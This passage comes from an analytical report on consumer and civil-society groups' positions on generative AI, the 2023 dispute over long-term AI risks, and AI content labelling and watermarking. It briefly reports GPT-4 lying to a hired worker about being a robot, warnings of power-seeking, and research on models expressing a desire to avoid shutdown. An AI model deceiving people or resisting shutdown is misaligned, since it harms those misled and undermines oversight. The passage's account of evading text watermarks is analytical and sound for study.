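Claypool and Hunt also wrote that they were not focusing on the more speculative threats, but that governments could prevent "nightmare scenarios" by slowing the deployment of new technology until it was proven safe. They reported OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 might take unprompted "power-seeking actions", and described the test in which GPT-4 lied to a hired worker about being a robot.

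These passages come shortly after the sentence about human agency. They are consistent with it only if "agency" means responsibility, so that OpenAI is responsible for whatever GPT-4 does unprompted. If Claypool and Hunt meant that a model does only what a person directs it to do, OpenAI's warning was evidence against their claim.

Weissman wrote that scenarios in which AI becomes self-aware and puts its own needs first "can't be dismissed out of hand", but that other threats were more immediate and more certain. Unlike the Norwegian council, Weissman put bioweapons and nuclear weapons near the top of the list of dangers. Public Citizen was also planning a campaign against weapons that can kill without a human decision.

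Claypool and Hunt also noticed an early step towards agents. OpenAI was developing plug-ins that would let ChatGPT book flights, order groceries and shop. Claypool and Hunt discussed these in relation to market concentration, because a company that stands between shoppers and shops can charge a commission and raise prices. They also discussed the plug-ins' environmental effects, because air travel would be one of the first industries to benefit. They expected the model to act in the world, and they asked who would profit from it, as a consumer organisation would ask about any new middleman. They focused on this because of the organisation's mandate, not because they thought the model was incapable of acting.

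### Fears that assumed capable machines

Both American groups put deception first. The opening chapter by Fergusson and colleagues covered scams, disinformation, unintended misinformation, computer security and clickbait. It included a case study on the 2024 election, in which AI-written scripts might scare people away from voting. Claypool and Hunt began with a chapter called "Damaging Democracy". The Norwegian council started with the power of the large technology companies and then turned to manipulation.

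Much of their evidence was only weeks or months old. Both American reports cited a test by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which Google's chatbot Bard produced text promoting false narratives in 78 of 100 cases. Fergusson and colleagues also cited a 2021 study in which phishing emails written by GPT-3 worked better than those written by people. Claypool and Hunt listed a deepfake, seen by millions, in which President Biden announced a military draft for the war in Ukraine. The Norwegian Consumer Council repeated an estimate, which it attributed to the EU police agency Europol, that about 90% of online content might be AI-generated by 2026.

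These concerns assumed capable models, since a scam email has to read well and a cloned voice has to fool close relatives. The Norwegian council expected the danger to grow as models improved. It cited a study that found GPT-4 more likely than its predecessor to produce misinformation when asked. It also noted that a user who has received 99 accurate answers from a chatbot is less likely to notice that the hundredth is wrong. The groups therefore expected progress, but mainly in fluency, cost and persuasiveness. They said much less about whether models would get better at reasoning or at carrying out long tasks.

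The claim that models lack understanding accounts for only some of these fears. It helps explain why a chatbot confidently invents a court case or a newspaper article. But whether the model understands disinformation makes no difference to people who spread it knowingly.

### The Norwegian council's demands

The final chapter of *Ghost in the machine* contains about forty principles and demands. The Norwegian Consumer Council called on enforcement agencies to investigate under existing data-protection, competition, product-safety and consumer law, without waiting for the AI Act. It wanted them to be able to recall a model like any faulty product, order its deletion, and impose heavy fines. It also wanted consumers to be able to reach a human in customer service at no extra cost, have their personal data deleted from models, and sue as a group.

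For lawmakers, its main requests were these:

- Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with a generative AI system. Public and private organisations would have to disclose AI-generated content that might affect consumers' decisions, their rights or democratic processes.
- The law would ban some manipulative techniques. This might mean significant restrictions on chatbots that speak in the first person, use emojis or simulate emotions, with stricter rules where children use them.
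- Some uses might need a regulator's approval before release, for example where a model could exploit children or discriminate against them.
- A company would have to assess the risks before deploying a system, and refrain from deploying it if it could not reduce them to an acceptable level.
- Independent researchers and agencies would be able to audit a system's training data, labelling, content moderation and algorithms.
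- Liability rules would make clear which company in the supply chain has to pay for harm.
- Developers would register their base models publicly and publish the energy, water and carbon costs of their systems.

The council's proposed limits on human-like chatbots depend most directly on how it described the technology. It argued that a model that simulates emotion is "inherently manipulative", which follows only if the model has no emotions to express. But the council also had evidence that does not depend on this argument. Replika, an artificial companion app, cut back its features in early 2023 after the Italian data-protection authority found that it was collecting children's data without a legal basis. Users who had treated the app as a romantic partner were heartbroken, although it had never been presented as anything but software. Their attachment could hurt them whether or not the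 app had feelings. The case also shows why the council wanted more than a notice saying "this is an AI".

The council proposed the disclosure duty despite having little faith in technical marks. It had explained that a screenshot strips out provenance metadata (signed information, attached to a file, about how the file was made), that a user can crop out a visible label, and that a slight change of colour can destroy a watermark. Anyone can remove the marking step from an open model. OpenAI's tool for detecting AI text was only 26% accurate. The council called it "technological solutionist" to believe that watermarks would solve the information crisis. Its proposed duty falls on organisations and covers only content with consequences. That could work for a bank or a newspaper, but an anonymous forger would ignore it.

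The council's demand that might have restricted the most powerful models came from its concern about the environment. It wanted companies to commit to measurable cuts in consumption by fixed dates, and acknowledged that this might make the bigger models smaller and less ambitious. People who feared losing control of AI wanted similar limits on the largest models, but the council's reasons were carbon emissions and water use.

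The council complained that companies siphon off art, articles and selfies, usually without consent, to enrich themselves, and its report has a section on intellectual property. Yet none of its forty demands would require developers to pay artists and writers or ask permission to use their work, which is difficult to explain if the remix description drove the demands. The artists and screenwriters who made the no-novelty claim described the technology the same way but made different demands because they were defending their own income, while the council represents consumers.

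### Bills, licences and a pause

American advocates had no AI Act to amend, so Fergusson and colleagues mostly turned to existing bills and powers. One bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would have limited companies to the personal data they reasonably needed for a stated purpose, and so restricted the use of such data in training. Another would have made it illegal to deceive or intimidate voters, "regardless of the means". That ban would have applied whether or not someone used AI, so it did not depend on any view of how AI works.

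Fergusson and colleagues also wanted mandatory audits and impact assessments, bans on manipulative or unacceptably risky uses, and, citing Italy's use of data-protection law, court orders to halt systems that lacked safeguards. They asked companies to make clear when AI is in use, keep generative AI to low-risk settings, and share profits with the workers who helped build the systems.

Public Citizen asked for much more. Claypool and Hunt ended their report by calling for a pause until governments had strong safeguards in place. In a separate, undated list of recommendations, Public Citizen called for an extended pause on both developing and deploying generative AI. Whether or not there was a pause, it wanted a new federal agency with at least 2,500 full-time staff. The agency could require licences for technologies such as large language models "before they are trained and deployed", and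 revoke them if a company broke the rules.

Public Citizen's other recommendations were closer to those of the Norwegian council, but usually stricter. The group wanted a prominent notice on all AI-generated content, including text, with few exceptions. It wanted to ban deepfakes from political advocacy and to forbid AI tools from presenting themselves as human. It also wanted to require approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before consumer health tools could be sold, and to bar dominant technology companies from buying AI start-ups.

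Public Citizen based its case for the pause mainly on present harms. It said the "definite risks" were enough to justify a pause, and mentioned "extraordinary but more speculative risks" only in passing. It argued that delay would do society less damage than harms that might be irreversible. A group could therefore demand a pause, as people who feared losing control of AI did, without giving that fear much weight.

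The demand for a licence before training is harder to justify from the listed harms. Most of the damage in *Sorry in Advance!* begins when a company releases a product, so a licence before release would be enough to prevent it. A check before training makes more sense if the worry is energy use, unlawfully collected data, or abilities that nobody can predict. Public Citizen wanted the agency to deal with "unforeseen problems", but it did not explain why companies should need a licence before training.

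Public Citizen is therefore the clearest counter-example to the idea that assumptions about AI capability produced the policy priorities. Claypool and Hunt claimed without qualification that AI has no agency, yet their organisation asked for the strongest controls. Its demands resemble older product-safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe before selling it. That principle applies equally to a machine that only remixes existing material and one that plans.

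### What EPIC changed in 2024

EPIC published a sequel a year later. In *Generating Harms*, Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues added chapters on elections, privacy, the degradation of data and the licensing of content for AI. The 2023 report had covered elections in a short case study, but by 2024 there were real cases to discuss. Automated calls that cloned President Biden's voice had urged Democrats shortly before the New Hampshire primary to save their votes for November. A fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote had circulated days before an election in Slovakia. Politicians had also begun to dismiss real recordings as AI fakes.

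The privacy chapter dealt with how much training data models need. It cited an estimate from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, that a model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens of text. The chapter argued that developers who need that much will collect whatever they can find, including medical details, false accusations and illegal images. This criticism does not depend on whether the model later remixes the data or learns something general from it.

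Some of the new demands were aimed at developers. In 2024, Fergusson and colleagues wanted AI companies to stop their systems from imitating known politicians, filter out known election falsehoods, and keep the filters up to date. They also recommended regular independent audits. They called watermarks and labels on AI images "an imperfect fix", because the marks hardly worked for text or audio and bad actors could fake or remove them. EPIC had thus come to share the Norwegian council's doubts about these marks.

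In 2023 EPIC called long-term risks speculative. In the introduction to the sequel, the EPIC lawyer Calli Schroeder called them hypothetical and accused the industry of using them to distract people from present harms. EPIC's objection had hardened and now concerned the motives of the people raising the risks. Schroeder offered no new evidence in the introduction about what the models could do.

| Text | Account of the technology | What it sets aside | Labels and disclosure | Strongest controls |
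|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claypool and Hunt, April 2023 | Produces new content from patterns; no grasp of truth; human agency behind every action | Speculative threats, as outside its focus, though regulation could prevent them | No detailed demand | Pause until safeguards exist |
| Fergusson and colleagues, May 2023 | Trained for plausible text, with truth a side effect | AI takeover, as speculative | Companies make clear when AI is in use | Court orders to halt unsafe systems; bans on some uses |
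| Norwegian Consumer Council, June 2023 | "Mash-up" of training content; no understanding or intention | AGI, because it does not exist and models cannot reason | Disclosure where content may affect consumers or democracy | Pre-approval for some uses; recall or deletion |
| Weissman, autumn 2023 | Computers generate their own content | Nothing outright; self-aware AI is less immediate | Labels on all AI content | Ban on election deepfakes |
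| Public Citizen, undated | None given | Nothing outright; speculative risks come second | Prominent notice on all AI content, including text | Extended pause; licence before training |
| Fergusson and colleagues, 2024 | Built on huge amounts of scraped, unchecked data | Existential risk, as an industry distraction | Watermarks an imperfect fix; disclosure or a ban for AI in political adverts | Required election filters; ban on deliberate election disinformation |

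### Shared advisers and shared evidence

The reports agree partly because the groups consulted the same people. Claypool and Hunt thanked Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, for feedback. A month later, Fergusson and colleagues thanked West and the privacy advocate Katharina Kopp for comments on an earlier draft. AI Now also published a brief in April 2023 urging the EU to cover general-purpose models in the AI Act.

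The Norwegian Consumer Council relied on European contributors, including BEUC, Miika Blinn of the German consumer federation vzbv, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Daniel Leufer of the international digital-rights group Access Now, and Marija Slavkovik and Anja Salzmann of the University of Bergen. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties then joined the launch.

The groups also drew on the same sources. All three 2023 reports cite "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The Norwegian council took its definition of a language model from the paper, Fergusson and colleagues cited it as an early warning about harms, and Claypool and Hunt quoted its "bright line" against imitating people. All three reports also describe how ChatGPT falsely linked a law professor to sexual harassment, and mention the machine-written articles on the technology site CNET. When the Norwegian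 council warned that long-term scenarios might draw attention away from current problems, it cited a post by Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". For a similar warning a few lines later, it cited Access Now, one of whose staff had contributed to the report. The council therefore got both the claim that language models lack understanding and the case for setting aside long-term risks partly from Bender.

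The three reports draw on the same few experts and news stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be. This applies to their descriptions of the technology as well as their list of harms. But an adviser who comments on a draft does not decide what an organisation asks for. West commented on both American reports, yet one group asked for an industry-wide pause while the other relied largely on existing bills, audits and court orders.

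## The dispute over long-term risks, 2023

In June 2023, the Norwegian Consumer Council warned that distant scenarios might distract lawmakers, joining a public dispute that had started in March. Some researchers and executives feared that more capable systems would escape human control or help cause a catastrophe. Their critics, many of them in or close to civil society groups, thought this fear was based on a misunderstanding of the technology and drew attention away from the harm companies were already causing.

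### From the pause letter to the UK summit

The dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It argued that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the proposed pause did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

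Much of the institute's list of rules could have come from a consumer group. It wanted new regulators, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and "provenance and watermarking systems" to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models. The research it cited on the risks of AI included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots".

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected in a statement on 31 March. They agreed with several of the recommendations and singled out provenance and watermarking, which they said they had proposed in 2021, though their paper had only raised watermarks as a question. People who thought that language models stitch words together and people who feared digital minds thus backed the same measure within days of each other. A group's support for marking AI content is therefore no sign that it thought models only remix.

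The two sides disagreed on most other points. Gebru and colleagues thought that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerated what the systems could do and led people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. They also thought it assigned agency to the software, when the builders should be held responsible. They said the institute had ignored three current harms: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was partly unfair, since the institute had asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take all the jobs, though it presented these as future choices. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to disclose synthetic media, publish their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output.

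Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the institute had also cited, objected instead that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats such as climate change. On her view, someone could think the models were quite limited and still worry about catastrophe.

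On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not. In the same release the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said governments should confront this risk while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. But the statement itself proposed no rule that would burden any signatory, which gave critics reason to be suspicious.

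On 12 August, Emily Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna made the critics' case to a general audience in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. In the version printed in February 2024, they wrote that language models have no understanding of text and cannot reason, and compared them to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toys that give stock answers at random. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data. Bender and Hanna replied that nobody could test this while OpenAI kept the data secret. Their complaint about the evidence was fair, but it did not show that the report was false. They concluded that corporate laboratories were steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". No other text in the dispute relies as heavily on the claim that models lack understanding as a reason to dismiss long-term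 risks.

The last text is an open letter of protest that more than 100 organisations and experts sent to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 October, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the meeting as the start of a global effort to identify and reduce the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the letter's signatories, including Amnesty International, Consumers International, the AI Now Institute and the main American and European union federations.

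The full text, which the TUC (Britain's Trades Union Congress) published as one of the organisers, calls the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks. The signatories objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules, while workers and affected communities had little say. They named dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and predictive policing as harms that people already faced. Most systems used for these purposes score or classify people and don't generate text or pictures, so a belief about whether ChatGPT remixes its training data could not have been the reason for listing these harms.

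The signatories were right about the summit's emphasis, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Sunak's own case was broader. In an Irish Times article (2023) published on the day of the letter, he warned of criminals, cyberattacks and disinformation, and wrote that "we should not be alarmist" about losing control of AI.

The two camps also overlapped. Five days before the summit letter, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a letter calling for American policies on both present harms and emerging threats. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, groups at the summit stressed the damage from existing systems but also asked governments to address "the full range of risks".

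### The distraction argument

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities that people fear are not real.
2. Talk of these capabilities serves the companies that build AI.
3. Lawmakers, journalists and the public have limited attention.
4. Talk of long-term risks therefore takes attention away from present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic reply. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Its version of the argument deals only with motives and effects, and omits the premise about capabilities that is central to Bender and Hanna's version.

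An essay in The Wire Science argued that there was "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that could form a hostile intent. One reply is that the pause letter was about models more powerful than GPT-4, so the limits of existing models could not settle the matter. Another is that some catastrophes do not require the machine to have any intent. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish misuse and accidents from the risk of systems pursuing their own goals, and cite a drug-design model that researchers easily repurposed to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. A machine that only recombined known chemistry might do the same. The essay's premise about capability is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will pursue its own goals, but hardly a reason to dismiss misuse and accidents.

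The argument that long-term AI risks distract from present harms depends on the premise that those risks are not real, more than its supporters usually admitted. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with discussion of "actual risks". The word "actual" assumes that the long-term risks are not real. If both kinds of risk are real, the question is how to divide hearing time between them.

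The premise about company interests is stronger. Warning of a hypothetical threat costs a company less than paying for its training data, and it makes the product sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down their dangers, and that many signatories of the extinction statement had nothing to sell. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, which they attribute to ChatGPT and not to talk of extinction. They also report that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted attention on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. The distraction argument could therefore suit a company too. Even when a company profits from a warning, the warning may be true.

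*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* responds to the concern about limited attention by arguing that worry about one AI risk often increases worry about others. Attention to extinction might instead come at the expense of a topic unrelated to AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Long-term risks did not crowd out everything else in these cases, but it is unclear what lawmakers would have done for workers or consumers if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

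### A test on the public

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the conclusion directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

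Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's about immediate risks and a third's about benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

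The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

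| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First measured | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only the impact rating in Study 2 suggested distraction, and the effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, although that study had no British participants. The one clear effect, on capability in Study 1, was in the opposite direction. In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run.

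But the critics were mostly worried about lawmakers and regulators, and a survey experiment provides little evidence about them. Participants can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between the two subjects. Lawmakers also hear from lobbyists for months, while the participants read five headlines once. The experiments could not measure who gets invited to a summit, which research receives grants or which specialists an agency hires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise presents the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions.

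A researcher could test the claim about lawmakers by counting hearings, bills, staff and enforcement cases on fraud, bias and privacy before and after May 2023. Because ChatGPT raised interest in every AI topic at once, the comparison would have to include countries where the extinction debate got little coverage.

### Rules for now and rules for later

Barrett and Hendrix (2023) tried to get round the dispute in *Safeguarding AI*, a June 2023 report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. They argued that the best preparation for any existential threat was to regulate the risks "right in front of us". The summit letter later made the same point in a sentence.

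Barrett and Hendrix described a language model as a kind of "rocket-fueled autocomplete" and were confident that such models did not themselves threaten humanity. But they also discussed research at the AI company Anthropic which found that training on human feedback could make models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. They wrote that the models could not act on this desire, but that the same desire would be far more troubling in a future system able to act in the physical world.

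They wanted companies to test systems in the laboratory, prove them safe before release, and withhold any "risky creations" whose behavior developers could not explain. They also recommended watermarks, enforcement of existing law, a federal privacy act, and either a stronger FTC or a new agency to oversee large language models.

The argument that present-day rules also prepare for later risks works well for institutions but less well for narrower rules. An agency with engineers, the right to inspect models and the power to stop a release would be useful against both fraud and loss of control. A label on an AI-generated image, or a right to have personal data deleted, does nothing about a model that resists its operators. Testing before release also comes too late if a system does its damage inside the company that is building it.

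### What explains the priorities

The belief that models could not reason or act most clearly influenced what critics left out. The Norwegian council gave it as its reason for excluding artificial general intelligence, and it led Bender and Hanna to treat loss of control as fantasy. It explains much less about what the groups demanded. Barrett and Hendrix called the technology autocomplete but still wanted developers to understand their models before selling them, and Public Citizen asked for a pause even though it denied that AI has agency.

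The groups' mandates and legal expertise explain their demands better. Gregory (2023), in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, told a US Senate subcommittee that his human rights organisation, WITNESS, had worked on deepfakes and synthetic media since 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Unions wrote about dismissal. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected to surveillance already under way in Britain in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. Lawyers also need a client and a statute, and nobody can sue on behalf of the victims of a system that does not exist. But a mandate explains only why a group leaves out other risks, as when a consumer group does not mention bioweapons. It does not explain why a group would call those risks a distraction.

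The groups usually said they were putting documented harms first. That description fits fabricated accusations, biased scoring and leaked personal data, but it fits election disinformation less well. In spring 2023 the American groups' warnings about AI in the 2024 campaign were largely forecasts, so these groups were willing to act on a forecast when the danger was close and familiar.

The coming election explains why deception ranked so high among concerns in Washington, but not why a Norwegian agency or a British union federation had similar worries. The election also made using existing powers more attractive than passing a new law, because Barrett and Hendrix feared that senior Republicans would not want to give President Biden a major law to sign before the vote.

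Distrust of industry explains the tone. Barrett and Hendrix noted that the companies calling for regulation had no plans to slow down without it, and that Meta had publicly endorsed rules for social media while its lobbyists opposed specific bills. EPIC's harder line on long-term risks in 2024 fits this explanation well, because it was based on the industry's motives. But distrust can also lead to harsher demands, as it did at Public Citizen.

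Funding is the weakest of these explanations, at least on the public evidence. The Future of Life Institute had received money from Musk, and the NYU centre thanked Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Open Society Foundations. But donors tend to choose organisations that already agree with them, so a match between their views is weak evidence that the funding shaped an organisation's position. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but they did so on 1 November 2023, after that year's main reports had come out.

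Campaigners may also have led with present harms to win supporters, whatever they believed about the future. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

These causes overlap, and a report from 2023 can fit several of them. They make different predictions about what the groups would do later:

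| Main cause | What the groups should do after 2023 |
|---|---|
| Belief that models cannot reason or act | Add demands about loss of control once models carry out long tasks |
| Mandate and legal expertise | Take up agents only where they affect members, for example in shopping or hiring |
| Documented harms | Wait for real victims, and discount laboratory demonstrations |
| The 2024 elections | Give deepfakes and disinformation less space after November 2024 |
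| Distrust of industry | Take long-term risks more seriously if companies start to play them down |
| Funding | Change course when grants change, with differences between groups that have different donors |

Groups' reactions to a convincing laboratory demonstration of a model resisting its operators would be especially informative about why they had set the risk aside. The demonstration should sway a group that thought models incapable of such behaviour, but matter much less to one that was waiting for evidence of actual victims or keeping to its remit. Drafts and minutes from 2023 would be better evidence still, because they could show whether anyone proposed a demand about loss of control and, if so, why colleagues removed it.

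## Labelling and deepfake rules, 2023 to 2026

Marking AI content was one of the few demands that both the pause letter and its critics supported in March 2023. By December 2026, the European Union required it by law, as did most American states for election material. Civil society groups were only partly responsible, because lawmakers and companies had started work on many of these measures before the 2023 reports came out. The rules also depend on technical tools that several of the groups distrusted.

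### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A label is a notice people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" under a video. Either the platform or the person who posts the content adds it. Labels are easy to crop out, and they can mislead when they are accurate only in a narrow sense. In spring 2024 Meta began marking Instagram pictures "Made with AI" when the file contained traces of an AI editing tool. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after light retouching, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

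The main standard for provenance metadata, the signed record attached to a file, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works roughly like this:

1. The camera or AI program writes a record of what made the file and how someone edited it.
2. Software calculates a "hash" of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and adds it to the record.
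3. The maker of the camera or program signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If both match, the record is genuine and belongs to this file.

A provenance record is hard to forge, but it is easily lost. Screenshots don't preserve it, and many platforms strip it when they compress an upload. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake, since most genuine pictures have none either.

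A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a picture, it consists of changes to many pixels that are too small for people to notice, but a detector can add them up. Heavy editing can destroy the watermark. A detector usually recognises only one company's watermark, so a platform needs a separate detector for each company.

All three tools can show that something came from AI, but none can rule it out, because a forger can use a generator that leaves no mark, such as a downloaded open model with the marking step removed. The tools therefore work less well against people who intend to deceive, who were the groups' main fear.

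### A watermark made of word choices

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. It needs no retraining of the model. The paper cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" among the works that explain why people need to detect machine-written text. Researchers still use the scheme as a test case, for example in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026).

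Before the model picks each token, the program feeds the previous token into a secret rule that randomly divides the vocabulary into a "green" share, γ, and a "red" remainder. The program then adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e<sup>δ</sup> before the program rescales the probabilities. When δ is 2, the multiplier is about 7.4.

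A model completing "The cat slept on the" might give "sofa" a probability of 0.6, "roof" 0.3 and "piano" 0.1. If the rule makes "roof" and "piano" green and "sofa" red, then with δ at 2 the probabilities become about 0.17 for "sofa", 0.62 for "roof" and 0.21 for "piano", so the model will probably choose "roof". A reader notices nothing odd, since all three words make a fine sentence. When one word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the adjustment hardly changes the probabilities and the text stays correct.

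A detector does not need the model. It needs only the rule, with which it recreates the colours and counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the rule will hit green words by luck about γT times. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. About one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked when z exceeds 4, which wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 32,000. That seems safe enough for one essay, but a system that checked a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 30 of them.

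In their own test, with about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts, which contained 159.5 green tokens on average. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had few words to choose from, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

That failure is relevant to the description of AI as a remixing machine. A model that could only copy its training text word for word would have no choices in which to hide a watermark, so anyone who asks for text watermarks is assuming that the model has several good ways to continue a sentence. A machine that shuffles short phrases would also have such choices. This therefore rules out only the crudest version of the no-novelty claim, that models copy their training text verbatim.

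The watermark can survive some tampering. In the strictest version of the scheme, the model uses only green words. An attacker who knows the rule and changes 200 words out of 1,000 can spoil at most 400, since each change also affects the colour of the next word. The remaining 600 green words still give a z of 6.3. Paraphrasing is a bigger problem. If rewording returns half of the 200-token passage to chance, the expected green count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1, a score that about one human passage in 60 would reach. Texts shorter than 16 tokens cannot be detected, because they score below 4 even if every token is green.

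Companies also have a commercial reason not to watermark text. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had held it back. Nearly a third of the ChatGPT users surveyed by the company had said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Google did add a text watermark to its Gemini chatbot that year. But a company that watermarks its text when its rivals don't risks losing customers to them, which is a good argument for requiring every company to do it.

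### What readers do with a label

In experiments, labels have had a modest effect at best, and some of that effect is unwelcome. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, but the effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". The "AI-generated" label reduced trust in true headlines as well as false ones, and in headlines written by people as well as those written by AI. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

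Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a message's author as an AI or a human expert did not significantly change how much the message persuaded people. They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies and told some of them that the author was an AI, others that it was a human expert, and others nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

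These results can both be right, because people can weigh an argument for themselves but have little except the source by which to judge a headline. The label doesn't help readers tell true from false in either case, because it describes how the content was made. A notice on all AI text, as Public Citizen wanted, might therefore make people doubt an accurate flood warning as much as an invented quotation. The Norwegian Consumer Council's proposal, limited to content with consequences for consumers or democracy, looks better on this evidence, though it would not solve the problem.

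Labelling only some AI content may do harm. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people thought the unmarked false headlines were more accurate. If the same happens with AI labels, a platform that labels a third of AI videos may make the other two thirds more believable.

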